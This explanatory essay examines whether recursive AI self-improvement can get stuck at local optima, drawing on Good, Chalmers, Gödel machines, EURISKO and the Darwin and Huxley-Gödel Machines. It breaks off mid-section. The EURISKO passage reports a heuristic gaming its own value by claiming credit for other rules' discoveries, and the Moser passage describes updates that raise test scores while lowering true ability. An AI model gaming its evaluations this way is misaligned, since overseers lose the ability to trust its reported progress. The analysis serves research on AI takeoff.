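# Path dependence and local optima in recursive self-improvement and models of AI takeoff

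## What would it mean for self-improving AI to get stuck?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help create more capable AI systems, which then help create even more capable ones. Forecasts of very fast AI progress usually depend on this loop, because it could let each advance speed up the next without waiting for more human researchers. How far the loop can go is an open question. A process of many small improvements can continue for a long time, but it can also get stuck at a mediocre design that no small change improves, even though much better designs exist. Where it gets stuck may depend on where it started.

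The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, he also said it was more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That didn't happen, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

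Good's argument has a gap, though. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine designs better than people do, then it can presumably improve on itself. It is less certain that the second machine can do the same. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but it also has a harder job because it must improve on a better machine. Whether the added skill is enough to overcome the added difficulty is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition. Good left it open, declining to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

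The term recursive self-improvement (RSI) is now used broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of the mathematics of such loops, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon die away. AI can contribute at many points. It can help design faster chips, make pretraining (the long first stage of a model's training) cheaper or more effective, or fine-tune a finished model. It can also leave the model unchanged and rewrite its scaffold, the code, tools and prompts that make a language model an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, adds two routes that need no new design. AI systems can produce data, such as proofs or software tools, that train or assist their successors, and groups of AI systems can specialise and spend the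 effort they save on further improvement. According to the report, weak loops that still involve people are arguably running already.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models now write most of its code, but people still mainly choose which problems to work on. Speeding up AI research also doesn't necessarily make it recursive. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents already make training and other products of research more efficient, but not the research process itself. More efficient training helps produce the next model, but the process is recursive only if that model is better at finding such improvements.

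### Designs as a landscape

We can picture every possible AI design as a point on a map, where two points are adjacent if a single change turns one design into the other. The height of each point is that design's capability on a fixed set of tasks, given a fixed budget of data and computing power, so improving a system means moving uphill.

The landscape picture comes from biology, where height stands for reproductive success. For AI, the landscape is enormous. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) counts the programs that fit into one terabyte of memory and gets a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs crash or loop forever. No search will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of the possible programs, so what matters is which designs a process can reach from its current one.

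Three neighbouring designs are enough to show the trouble. Take a coding system whose only adjustable part is the number of agents that work on each task, and suppose that each revision can add or remove one agent. One agent alone solves 50 tasks out of 100. Two agents that must agree before they submit anything often deadlock, and solve 40. Three agents settle their disagreements by majority vote, and solve 70. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

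A system that starts with one agent tries a second, gets a lower score and undoes the change, and it can repeat this forever. The one-agent design is a **local optimum**, which means that no change within the system's reach improves it, although better designs exist further away. The three-agent design is the **global optimum**, the best possible design. A system that starts with two agents can improve by adding or removing one, so the result depends on which revision it tries first. It reaches a score of 70 if it adds an agent, but if it removes one, it stays at 50 for good. This is **path dependence**, which means that the outcome depends on the starting point and the order of steps as well as on which designs are possible.

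Whether a design is a local optimum depends on which revisions are "within the system's reach". If a revision could add two agents at once, the one-agent design would no longer be a local optimum, even though the scores were the same. Nor would it be one for a system that keeps the poor two-agent version on file and builds on it later. Harris likewise allows that temporarily less fit descendants could be a necessary step towards long-term success.

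Harris in fact gives up the landscape when he turns to AI. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. He uses a branching tree instead, in which each program designs descendants and the process never returns to an earlier program. A program is "reachable" if self-design from the starting program eventually produces it. Getting stuck looks different on a tree. There need be no valley to cross, only a branch that the starting program never grows. (Height also means something else in his model, namely the computing resources that humans allot to a program's descendants, which may or may not track capability.)

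The set of designs that a self-improving system can reach can grow as it works. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats such an agent as a language model with frozen weights (the numbers set by training) and a scaffold that the agent can change. An agent that keeps failing on an unreliable software test might write a small script to isolate the fault, which gives it a debugging tool for later work. The paper recommends finding out whether the set of reachable designs is fixed, in which case progress will level off, or expanding, in which case progress may continue. Frozen weights alone do not determine which is true. Forethought is more doubtful, and expects repeated scaffold redesign to bring some gains but no runaway growth unless the model changes too. Both views can be right, because a new tool expands what the agent can reach, but the same unchanged model still has to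 think of the tool.

### Four causes of a flat curve

A line of AI systems may stop becoming more capable because it has reached a local optimum, where better designs exist on the same budget but the self-improvement process cannot reach them. Other causes would produce much the same plateau in capability.

One way to get stuck is to hit a ceiling, a level that no design can pass. For example, even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Forethought's list of possible ceilings also includes the limits of neural networks, which may fall far below the best algorithm for the same compute, and the chance that self-improvement stalls because of limitations in the AI that started it. In both cases a different approach could go higher, so by the definitions used here they are local optima, or something close to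 them, rather than ceilings.

With diminishing returns, improvement continues but each step takes more effort than the last. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first (economists call this fishing out). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this effect as "frontier hardening", separately from how strongly better AI raises research productivity and how long that benefit takes to arrive. The separation is useful because research can get harder while progress speeds up, provided that AI raises research productivity fast enough.

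Whether returns diminish also depends on how progress is measured. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo ratings but would look exponential if measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Such a change of scale doesn't affect which designs are local optima. Taking the logarithm of every score, for example, leaves the ranking of the designs unchanged.

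Finally, a shortage of compute or data is a limit outside the AI's design, so it could slow progress sharply even if no design had reached a peak. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms contribute a factor of 3. If spending stopped growing, the combined yearly growth would fall from a factor of about 11 to 4.5.

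Anthropic's scenario of a stall groups several of these causes together: diminishing returns to scale, a missing capability that only a new architecture could supply, and a lack of energy or chips. The company considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far stayed on its curve. That is decent evidence that diminishing returns and shortages have not yet had a large effect, but it is much weaker evidence about local optima, because progress can stop at one without slowing first. In the example above, a system that goes from two agents to one improves by a quarter and then stops improving.

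The most informative measurement holds compute and data fixed and asks whether designs still get better.

| Cause of the plateau | Best capability at fixed compute and data | What would restart progress |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimum | Flat, but a design from another line of work does better on the same budget | A larger change, a detour through worse designs, or a new starting point |
| Ceiling | Flat, and lines of work with very different starting points all stop at the same level | Nothing |
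| Diminishing returns | Still rising, with each gain costlier than the last | Much more research effort |
| Shortage | Can keep rising while overall capability stalls | More compute or data |

In practice, these observations interfere with one another. A compute shortage may also slow design progress because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, even very fast digital researchers have to run large experiments and wait for the results. Extra compute can free a system from a local optimum by allowing more and bolder trials. A data shortage is partly due to the design, since one that learned more from each example would not be short of data. Evidence for a ceiling is the weakest, because it consists only of failures to find something better. Ten lines of work may stop at the same level because they all descend from the same earlier design. A local optimum is easier to identify, at least in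 hindsight. If a better design is found on the same budget, by any method, the old level was not a ceiling. If the old process had also stopped finding improvements no matter how large its budget, it was stuck.

The test can also cause the flat curve. Anthropic notes that benchmarks often saturate below 100 percent because some of their questions contain errors. An outside observer can switch to a harder benchmark, but a self-improving system relies on test scores to decide which changes to keep. If the test no longer separates better designs from worse ones, the system can't identify improvements, even though many may be close to its current design. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of good, scalable tests for superhuman ability the "Evaluation Problem" and rank it among the most plausible practical barriers to RSI.

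### Takeoff and the line of systems behind it

Takeoff is the rise from AI that roughly matches human researchers to AI far beyond them, and its speed is measured by how long that takes. Forecasting takeoff requires a growth rate, which has to be measured across a series of systems. A **lineage** is a series of AI systems in which each one built the next or served as its basis.

The Claude models are a loose example. Anthropic, citing measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks, both with a success rate of about one half. A forecaster who takes growth figures from these models is using them as the **reference lineage**. If the forecaster had instead followed the best system from any company at each date,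 or a single agent that rewrites its own scaffold, the figures might have been quite different.

Converting growth per generation into growth per year requires the **generation time**, which is how long one loop takes, from a system to its improved successor. Forethought's examples range from decades for a new chipmaking technology, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for a better scaffold. A forecast that combines the gains from one of these loops with the generation time of another doesn't describe any lineage of systems.

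Takeoff models extrapolate from a lineage's past improvement, but a lineage can stop improving early. In the toy system, going from two agents to one raises the score from 40 to 50. Someone who extrapolated that 25 percent gain would project a score of about 62 for the next generation, but the score stays at 50 from then on. Someone who watched the sibling that added an agent would record a 75 percent gain and project a score of 122, which is impossible on a test with 100 tasks. Both measured the gains correctly but assumed that the next improvement was within reach. The growth equations in takeoff models make the same assumption unless the modeller builds in a limit.

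Forethought observes that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. If progress can stall well before those limits, two explosions with different starting points may end at different levels of intelligence.

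## Can a self-improving system be trapped, in theory?

The one-agent system got stuck because it judged each revision only by the next test score. A system that also considered what a revision makes possible later might avoid that trap. Schmidhuber (2003) developed this idea fully in *Gödel Machines*, which describes a program that can rewrite all of its own code. He argued that, under certain assumptions, the program never settles for a local maximum. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls his design the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement, so it is a good test of how far a proof can rule out such traps.

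### How the Gödel machine works

The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. It has a single lifetime, divided into time steps. Its initial software has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, that interacts with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole program, including the searcher itself. The software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment (as far as the designer understands it) and the goal.

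The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each situation. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here t is the current time step, T is the last one, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment. The sum covers all remaining time, so the time spent searching for proofs counts too.

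To find a rewrite, the searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques. Each can propose a rewrite and build a proof about it line by line. The instructions for adding a line accept only axioms, valid inferences and observed facts, so no invalid step can get in. The machine then checks whether the last line has this form:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(carry on with the current program at time t₁)

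Schmidhuber calls this the target theorem. If the machine proves it before t₁, it hands control to the rewrite at t₁. The rewrite may replace almost anything in the software, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

The important part is the right-hand side of the inequality. A machine that carries on doesn't stand still, because it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite tomorrow. The utility of carrying on therefore already includes the value of every rewrite that the search would find later. This gives the global optimality theorem: for any utility function that can be written down formally, and assuming consistent axioms, making a proven rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines. If a better rewrite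 were on its way, and worth the wait, then the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it. (For this to hold in practice the axioms must also be true, since a valid proof from a false description of the world can recommend a harmful change.)

The theorem rules out greed, meaning accepting only immediate gains, as a cause of getting stuck. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a lifespan of 100 years that proves it will earn more in total if it spends ten years building faster hardware. A greedy system would never start. He also allows a looser version of the test, with "at least as high" in place of "higher", so the machine can make changes that neither help nor hurt. This would let it cross plateaus where a strict hill-climber stops.

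### What the theorem leaves out

Schmidhuber's rewrite is "globally optimal" relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial method of searching for proofs, so it may not be the best design in the whole space of designs. A Gödel machine ignores any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these may be about useful rewrites. Other rewrites may have proofs that are too long to find in the machine's lifetime. In either case, the machine can stay at a local optimum permanently.

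The machine's initial programming language also matters more than the word "optimal" suggests. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. If the language has 32 instructions, a technique ten instructions long gets a share of one in 32¹⁰, so finding its proof takes roughly a million billion times as long as running that technique alone. Schmidhuber's analysis of search speed treats this factor as a constant because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. But if another machine's language can express the same technique in three instructions, the factor is only about 33,000, and that machine may find within a day a rewrite that the first never finds. A machine can speed up its own searcher, but only after the slow searcher has proved that the change is worthwhile.

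Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, conclude that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine remains bound to whatever follows from its starting axioms. This is slightly too strong, because the machine can learn from experience by turning its observations into new theorems. But the starting axioms determine how an observation bears on the value of a rewrite, so a machine with poor axioms could observe a better design succeed and still be unable to prove that it should copy that design.

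Schmidhuber isn't troubled by these limits, since without a proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is fair as a remark about proof, but engineers routinely adopt unproven changes after testing them. A Gödel machine can also run experiments, provided it first proves that an experiment is worth the resources it is expected to use. That proof requires axioms that describe the machine and its surroundings well enough, and nobody has such axioms for a large language model. Genewein and colleagues list the need for complete self-knowledge among the formal barriers to this kind of self-improvement.

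The alternative is to test changes instead of proving things about them. Schmidhuber's earlier systems did this, undoing any self-modification that had not led to faster reward, and the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores. Testing has limits too. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider any automatic gate that examines a current program and a proposed replacement and always answers "accept" or "reject". They prove that no such gate can accept every replacement that is better and reject every one that is not, for all possible programs.

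The proof constructs a program that the gate misjudges. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. A randomized gate fails too, even if it only has to be right two times in three.

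In these terms the Gödel machine accepts only real improvements (if its axioms are true) but misses some. The proof doesn't show how much this limits the machine, because the improvement missed there is contrived, and missing one improvement doesn't trap a system that can find others. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can meet both demands if it tests each program for a limited time and considers a limited number of proposals. Success then refers only to the score on the limited test, and they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one, so a system following the chain gets steadily worse rather than stuck.

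### Does better intelligence make better designers?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what would have to be true for improvement to continue. He uses "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond the smartest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

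The last step restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction in which each machine creates a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as the machine exceeded its own creator, and enough repetitions produce AI++. Chalmers fills the gap in Good's version with an assumption he calls the **proportionality thesis**, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

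If the thesis holds and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also describes a case where the thesis fails, with gains of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Together, these gains raise intelligence by only about 21 percent, however many generations follow. But Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of designs, and only for enough generations to reach AI++.

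Chalmers calls the ways self-improvement could fail structural obstacles. Human intelligence could be close to the upper limit, or much higher levels could exist that people are not quite clever enough to start moving towards. Chalmers doubts both, and would find it surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of the maximum. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but replies that small differences in design ability can have large effects, as between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person, who invented nothing important. The comparison shows that talent matters, but not that whoever makes one breakthrough can make the next.

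Chalmers also considers whether a system could get stuck at a local maximum, from which no gradual step leads upwards. He thinks this is less likely because the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions and paths through it. Designers can also use what he calls "hill-leaping", which means spotting a promising region some distance away and jumping straight to it. He accepts that some regions may be inaccessible by either method, but expects gradual steps and leaps together to lead far beyond human ability. He gives no calculation to support this judgement and no example of such a leap.

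Later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on the paper. He wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of intelligence space, and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on them. He also relayed a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including the teaching of teachers, so a "teaching explosion" should follow, yet nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains also impose limits. AI design may well differ from teaching in this respect, but this has to be shown.

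*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) argues that Chalmers and other defenders of an intelligence explosion rely on implausible assumptions about growth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper cites research in which exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and intelligence clearly didn't grow that much. This is good evidence that adding hardware has diminishing returns, at least on the usual scales of performance. It is little evidence about whether a self-improving system can be trapped, because performance kept improving, and because Chalmers's thesis is about the designer's ability rather than the number of transistors.

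### Six designs in a row

A small example shows how proportionality and local optima are connected. Six designs stand in a row, with capabilities of 10, 14, 13, 12, 20 and 40. A system starts at the first and always moves to the best design within reach. Its reach is the number of places it can look in either direction, which grows with its capability. Reach equals capability divided by 5 in the first case and by 4 in the second, rounded down in both.

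| Current capability | Capability divided by 5 | Capability divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reach 2, moves to 14 | Reach 2, moves to 14 |
| 14 | Reach 2, finds only 10, 13 and 12, stops | Reach 3, moves to 20 |
| 20 | Never gets here | Reach 5, moves to 40 |

Both cases have the same landscape and the same first step. The outcome depends on whether the capability gained at the peak lets the system search past the dip. The next better design is three places away from the peak, where capability is 14. With a divisor of 5, the system needs a capability of 15 to search that far, so it falls one point short and ends with about a third of the capability it could have had.

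Chalmers's thesis holds with a divisor of 4. The system at 10 can create at best a 14, and the system at 14 can create a 20, so a 40 percent gain in capability improves the best possible successor by 43 percent. The next gain, from 14 to 20, doubles the best possible successor's capability. The thesis fails with a divisor of 5, where the same 40 percent gain doesn't improve the best possible successor at all. A single failure at the wrong point is enough to end the lineage, and an average over many generations could easily hide that failure.

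The starting point matters as well. With a divisor of 5, a system that starts at 13 can reach 20 and then 40 because it is closer to the better designs, even though it starts out less capable than the system stuck at 14. The stuck system could have taken this route, since 13 was within its reach from the beginning, but it selected a nearby design with a higher score.

A Gödel machine could avoid this mistake if its axioms described the whole row. Suppose its utility is the sum of its capabilities over the next three steps. Going to 14 and staying there gives 42, while going to 13, 20 and 40 gives 73, so it could prove that the lower design is the better choice. If its axioms covered only designs up to two places away, it could not prove this. It could also be right to reject the detour if only one step remained, since 14 is more than 13.

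### Reasons why reach may not grow

In the example, reach always grows with capability. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects arguments that cast doubt on this, as well as arguments about absolute limits. For example, physics limits how much any computer can do, and no player can improve on a perfect strategy for checkers, which researchers have solved. Absolute limits would eventually stop every lineage, but they don't explain why one would stop early.

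Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" could trap a self-improving system. A system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it becomes more complex, so one that starts out able to analyse itself fully may lose that ability as it improves. The distance it could move from its current design would then shrink as its capability rose, and the most capable systems would be the easiest to trap. How serious the obstacle is depends on how much self-understanding improvement requires. Replying to a similar objection, Chalmers pointed out that artificial evolution and machine learning can produce capable systems without complete self-knowledge. The obstacle is therefore a bigger problem for a Gödel machine than for a system that trains its successor on data and tests the result.

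Yampolskiy also points out that almost every change is a trade-off. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, it isn't obvious which is the improvement. Undetected bugs are a related problem, because a bug that does no immediate harm can pass from generation to generation and combine with others until the system misjudges its successors.

Some of the obstacles come from logic. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength can't prove that everything it proves is true. A system that required such a proof before handing control to a successor with the same axioms would never hand over control. Another obstacle is the procrastination paradox, in which a system puts off a useful change forever because making it later is always just as good. The paradox arises only if waiting doesn't reduce the reward. In Schmidhuber's machine, delay usually does reduce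 it, so the machine has a reason to act now.

Yampolskiy reports a more general result by Matt Mahoney about programs that improve themselves without outside input. The information such a program gains by its nth version grows at most like the logarithm of n, because anyone who has the first version and the number n can reproduce the nth by running the process. A million generations add only about 20 bits. But a program can become much more capable without gaining much information. A perfect strategy for checkers contains almost no information beyond the rules and a search method, because a computer can work it out from them, yet it beats every human player who knows only the rules. The bound also doesn't apply to systems that run experiments, because they take in new information from outside.

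He also argues that intentional RSI is impossible. On his account, if a program can modify itself to solve a problem, the modification is part of its solution, so it could already solve the problem. This argument proves too much, since it would also mean that no student could learn to do anything new. Takeoff depends on how quickly a system can solve problems and how many resources it needs, and self-modification can change both.

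Yampolskiy's "convergence theory" is an argument against path dependence. He suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit, all self-improving systems will reach it, shrink their code for speed and arrive at the same smallest program, whatever design they started from. He notes that they may not converge if intelligence is unbounded, if several smallest programs exist, or if the systems are suited to different environments. A larger problem is that the argument assumes each system eventually reaches the upper limit, which a local optimum would prevent.

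### Ways out of a trap

The most direct reply is that a more capable designer can search further. The row of designs supports this reply only if reach grows fast enough, so evidence about real systems matters. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* describes an experiment by Xue and Yang, who let a language model design its own improvement process instead of following a fixed one. This beat the fixed procedures with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. Greater capability extended reach in that experiment only above a certain level, and a system just below that level would do worse by relying on its own judgement.

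A system could also abandon its current design and start from scratch. A Gödel machine can do this, because a single rewrite can replace nearly the whole program, but it still gets stuck if it can't prove which replacement is better. Chalmers's hill-leaping likewise requires the designer to recognise a good region from a distance. A new design also tends to start out untuned, so its first version may well score below a polished old one and look like a failure unless the system allows time to improve it.

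The argument that many dimensions make traps unlikely is harder to assess. At a peak, every available direction leads down. If each of 100 directions independently had an even chance of leading up, peaks would be extremely rare. But the directions aren't independent, and a system that has been improving for a long time has already used up many of those that led upwards. Local optima are much more common in another simple model, where each design has n yes-or-no features and a random score, and each revision flips one feature. The probability that a design scores higher than all its neighbours, the designs one flip away, is 1/(n+1). With 10 features, about 93 of the 1,024 designs are local optima. With 20 features, the proportion falls by about half, but the number of local optima rises to roughly 50,000.

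Real designs lie somewhere between these two models, since similar designs tend to perform similarly but small changes can still break them. More dimensions also make improvements harder to find. If only one of a million possible changes improves the design and the system can test only a thousand, it has a one in a thousand chance of finding that change. The system is then effectively trapped, even though the design isn't a peak by the strict definition.

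Running several lines in parallel helps if they differ. In the row of six with a divisor of 5, two of the six starting points lead to 14 and four lead to 40. Three lines with independent random starts would all end at 14 one time in 27, while three copies that start at 10 will always all end at 14. AI systems built on the same model may behave more like the copies. *Audit the Scaffold* reports a test of 30 agents, all based on two models from one company, on 55 software problems. There was at least one problem that none of the agents solved, and there were 23 that more than half of them failed. Choosing the best answer from such a group reaches the best agent's limit sooner but can't go past it. Agents based on models from different companies might do better, but the test didn't include any.

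Finally, people can step in and restart the search. They can try something new without the proof that a Gödel machine needs or the higher score that a simple hill-climber needs. But they have to suspect that the system is stuck, which a flat curve alone can't show. Their help also becomes less useful as AI overtakes them, because they can restart the search only from designs they can build or at least describe. In the row of six, with a divisor of 5, if people can build only the first design, the system will climb to 14 again. If they can also build the design that scores 13, a restart from there leads to 40, but they would have to choose it over a system that already scores higher.

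## What happens when coding agents rewrite themselves?

The best-known early program that could rewrite its own methods was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford around 1980. Its predecessor, AM, explored elementary mathematics using a fixed set of heuristics, rules of thumb about which ideas to examine and how to vary them. AM rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, but its discoveries then became less and less interesting, because rules that suited sets and simple arithmetic worked poorly on the new concepts. In EURISKO, heuristics could edit each other just as they edited mathematical ideas. Each heuristic was a record with many fields that could be changed, such as when the rule applied, what it did and how valuable it had proved.

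Self-modification worked well for a while. Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for a national tournament of Traveller, a space war game, and won in 1981 and again in 1982 under changed rules. He gave the program only about 40 percent of the credit because he had reviewed its results and steered it. Self-modification also caused problems. One new heuristic soon reached nearly the highest possible value by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. To prevent such exploits, Lenat had to make some of the code impossible for the program to modify.

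EURISKO eventually ran out of improvements. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's early success to the programming language Lisp. A mathematical concept took only a few lines of Lisp, and a small change to those lines often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics needed much longer programs, and small changes to these programs were mostly useless, so EURISKO divided each rule into fields. That helped, but Lenat concluded that a program also needs broad general knowledge to tell promising changes from pointless ones. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down such knowledge by hand.

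### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Large language models already contain much of this general knowledge. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent, built with one of these models, that rewrites its own code. The agent makes a change and tests the result, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must first prove that the change will help.

The process starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or replaces whole files. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the scaffold can change. Each iteration has four steps:

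1. The system chooses a parent from the **archive**, a store of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the code. This produces a child agent.
3. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on larger sets if it does well.
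4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step could free the system from a local optimum. In the previous section's row of six designs, an archive would let the system stuck at 14 also build the design at 13, keep it, and later reach 40 from there.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects that an agent solves by editing the code. The starting agent solved 20.0 percent of the tasks, and the best agent in the final archive solved 50.0 percent. Its improvements included viewing files by line, replacing short pieces of text instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a task, then picking the best with another model call. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0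 percent on a 50-task sample.

The team also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version | What it modifies next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent in the archive, favouring high scores and few children | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | Agents from the archive, but the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
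| No archive | Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but this is weak evidence about ordinary hill-climbing. That version continues from the latest agent that can still edit code, even if that agent is worse than its parent, so one bad change harms all later agents, whereas a hill-climber would discard it. The greedy version is a fairer comparison, and it achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks.

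In the version without self-improvement, the starting agent writes every change. Progress soon tapers off, and only 32.5 percent of the children can still edit code, compared with 51.3 percent in the full system. This suggests that better agents were also better at modifying agents, an assumption the loop depends on.

### Did the archive cross a valley?

The last third of the gain could be due to escaping local optima. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. The greedy version would not have built on either of them.

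A dip on the winning path doesn't show that the parent was at a local optimum, though. The system may have missed other changes that would have improved the parent without a dip first. A child that scores slightly lower may also be just as good as its parent, because on 60 tasks chance can easily shift a score of 40 percent by 6 percentage points.

Measurement error could also hold back the greedy version. If a mediocre agent gets a lucky score, the greedy version keeps building on it until another agent beats that score. An archive protects against this because it keeps other agents available to build on. This advantage would exist even if there were no valleys between designs.

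The gap is probably not just luck, at least on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the greedy version scored 30.0 percent, far below that average. But the comparison ends after 80 iterations, so it can't show whether the greedy version had stopped improving or was only slower. Showing that it was trapped would require running it until more iterations no longer helped, or generating many children from the agent just before a dip and finding that none was better.

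Zhang and colleagues point out that every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection, so no path is closed if there is enough computing power. This guarantee is weak in a run of 80 iterations. The archive holds about 40 agents by the end, and the selection rule might give a low scorer so small a chance that it would wait longer than the entire run to be selected.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

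The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score as a sign that an agent will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this is often wrong. A high-scoring agent may have descendants that don't improve, while a weaker one may start a line that keeps improving. They call this the "metaproductivity-performance mismatch" (metaproductivity is the ability to produce good descendants). This mismatch makes hill-climbing risky, because a system that selects by current score will abandon the weaker agent.

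Their alternative uses the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define an agent's **clade metaproductivity** (CMP) as

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), over all a′ in the clade of a when the search ends ]

Here a is the agent, U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E averages over all the ways the rest of the search could go. CMP is the expected score of the best member of the agent's family once the budget runs out.

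This measure brings back the foresight of the original Gödel machine. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew every agent's true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under some simplifying assumptions. Only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, finding proofs costs nothing and every modification uses exactly one unit of the budget. No real system knows the true CMP, since it depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the family so far:

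estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the clade of a ÷ tests taken by the clade of a

Suppose agent A has passed 30 of 60 tests and its two children have each passed 12 of 30. Agent B has passed 24 of 60, and its two children have each passed 18 of 30. A's own score is higher, at 50 percent to B's 40. But the estimated CMP pools each agent's results with its children's, which gives A 54/120, or 45 percent, and B 60/120, or 50 percent, so the system favours B as the next parent.

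The definition refers to the best descendant, but the estimate is an average. To narrow the difference, the system tests agents that are doing well more often, which gives them more weight in the average. It chooses which agent to modify by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution around the clade's pass rate, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there have been fewer tests, so agents with little evidence have a reasonable chance early on. As the budget runs down, the distributions narrow and the system concentrates on the clades that look best.

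The CMP estimate can miss a route out of a local optimum, because a new agent has no descendants and its estimated CMP is therefore its own score. A low-scoring agent on such a route looks bad until the system has already produced descendants from it. The method can recognise a valuable detour sooner than a score-based rule, but it relies on chance to start the detour.

Wang and colleagues tested how well different measures predict success by comparing each agent's estimated value with the score of its best descendant. They did this for three systems, including the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system by Robeyns and colleagues. The greedy version in the table above copies SICA's approach. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. The weighted figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

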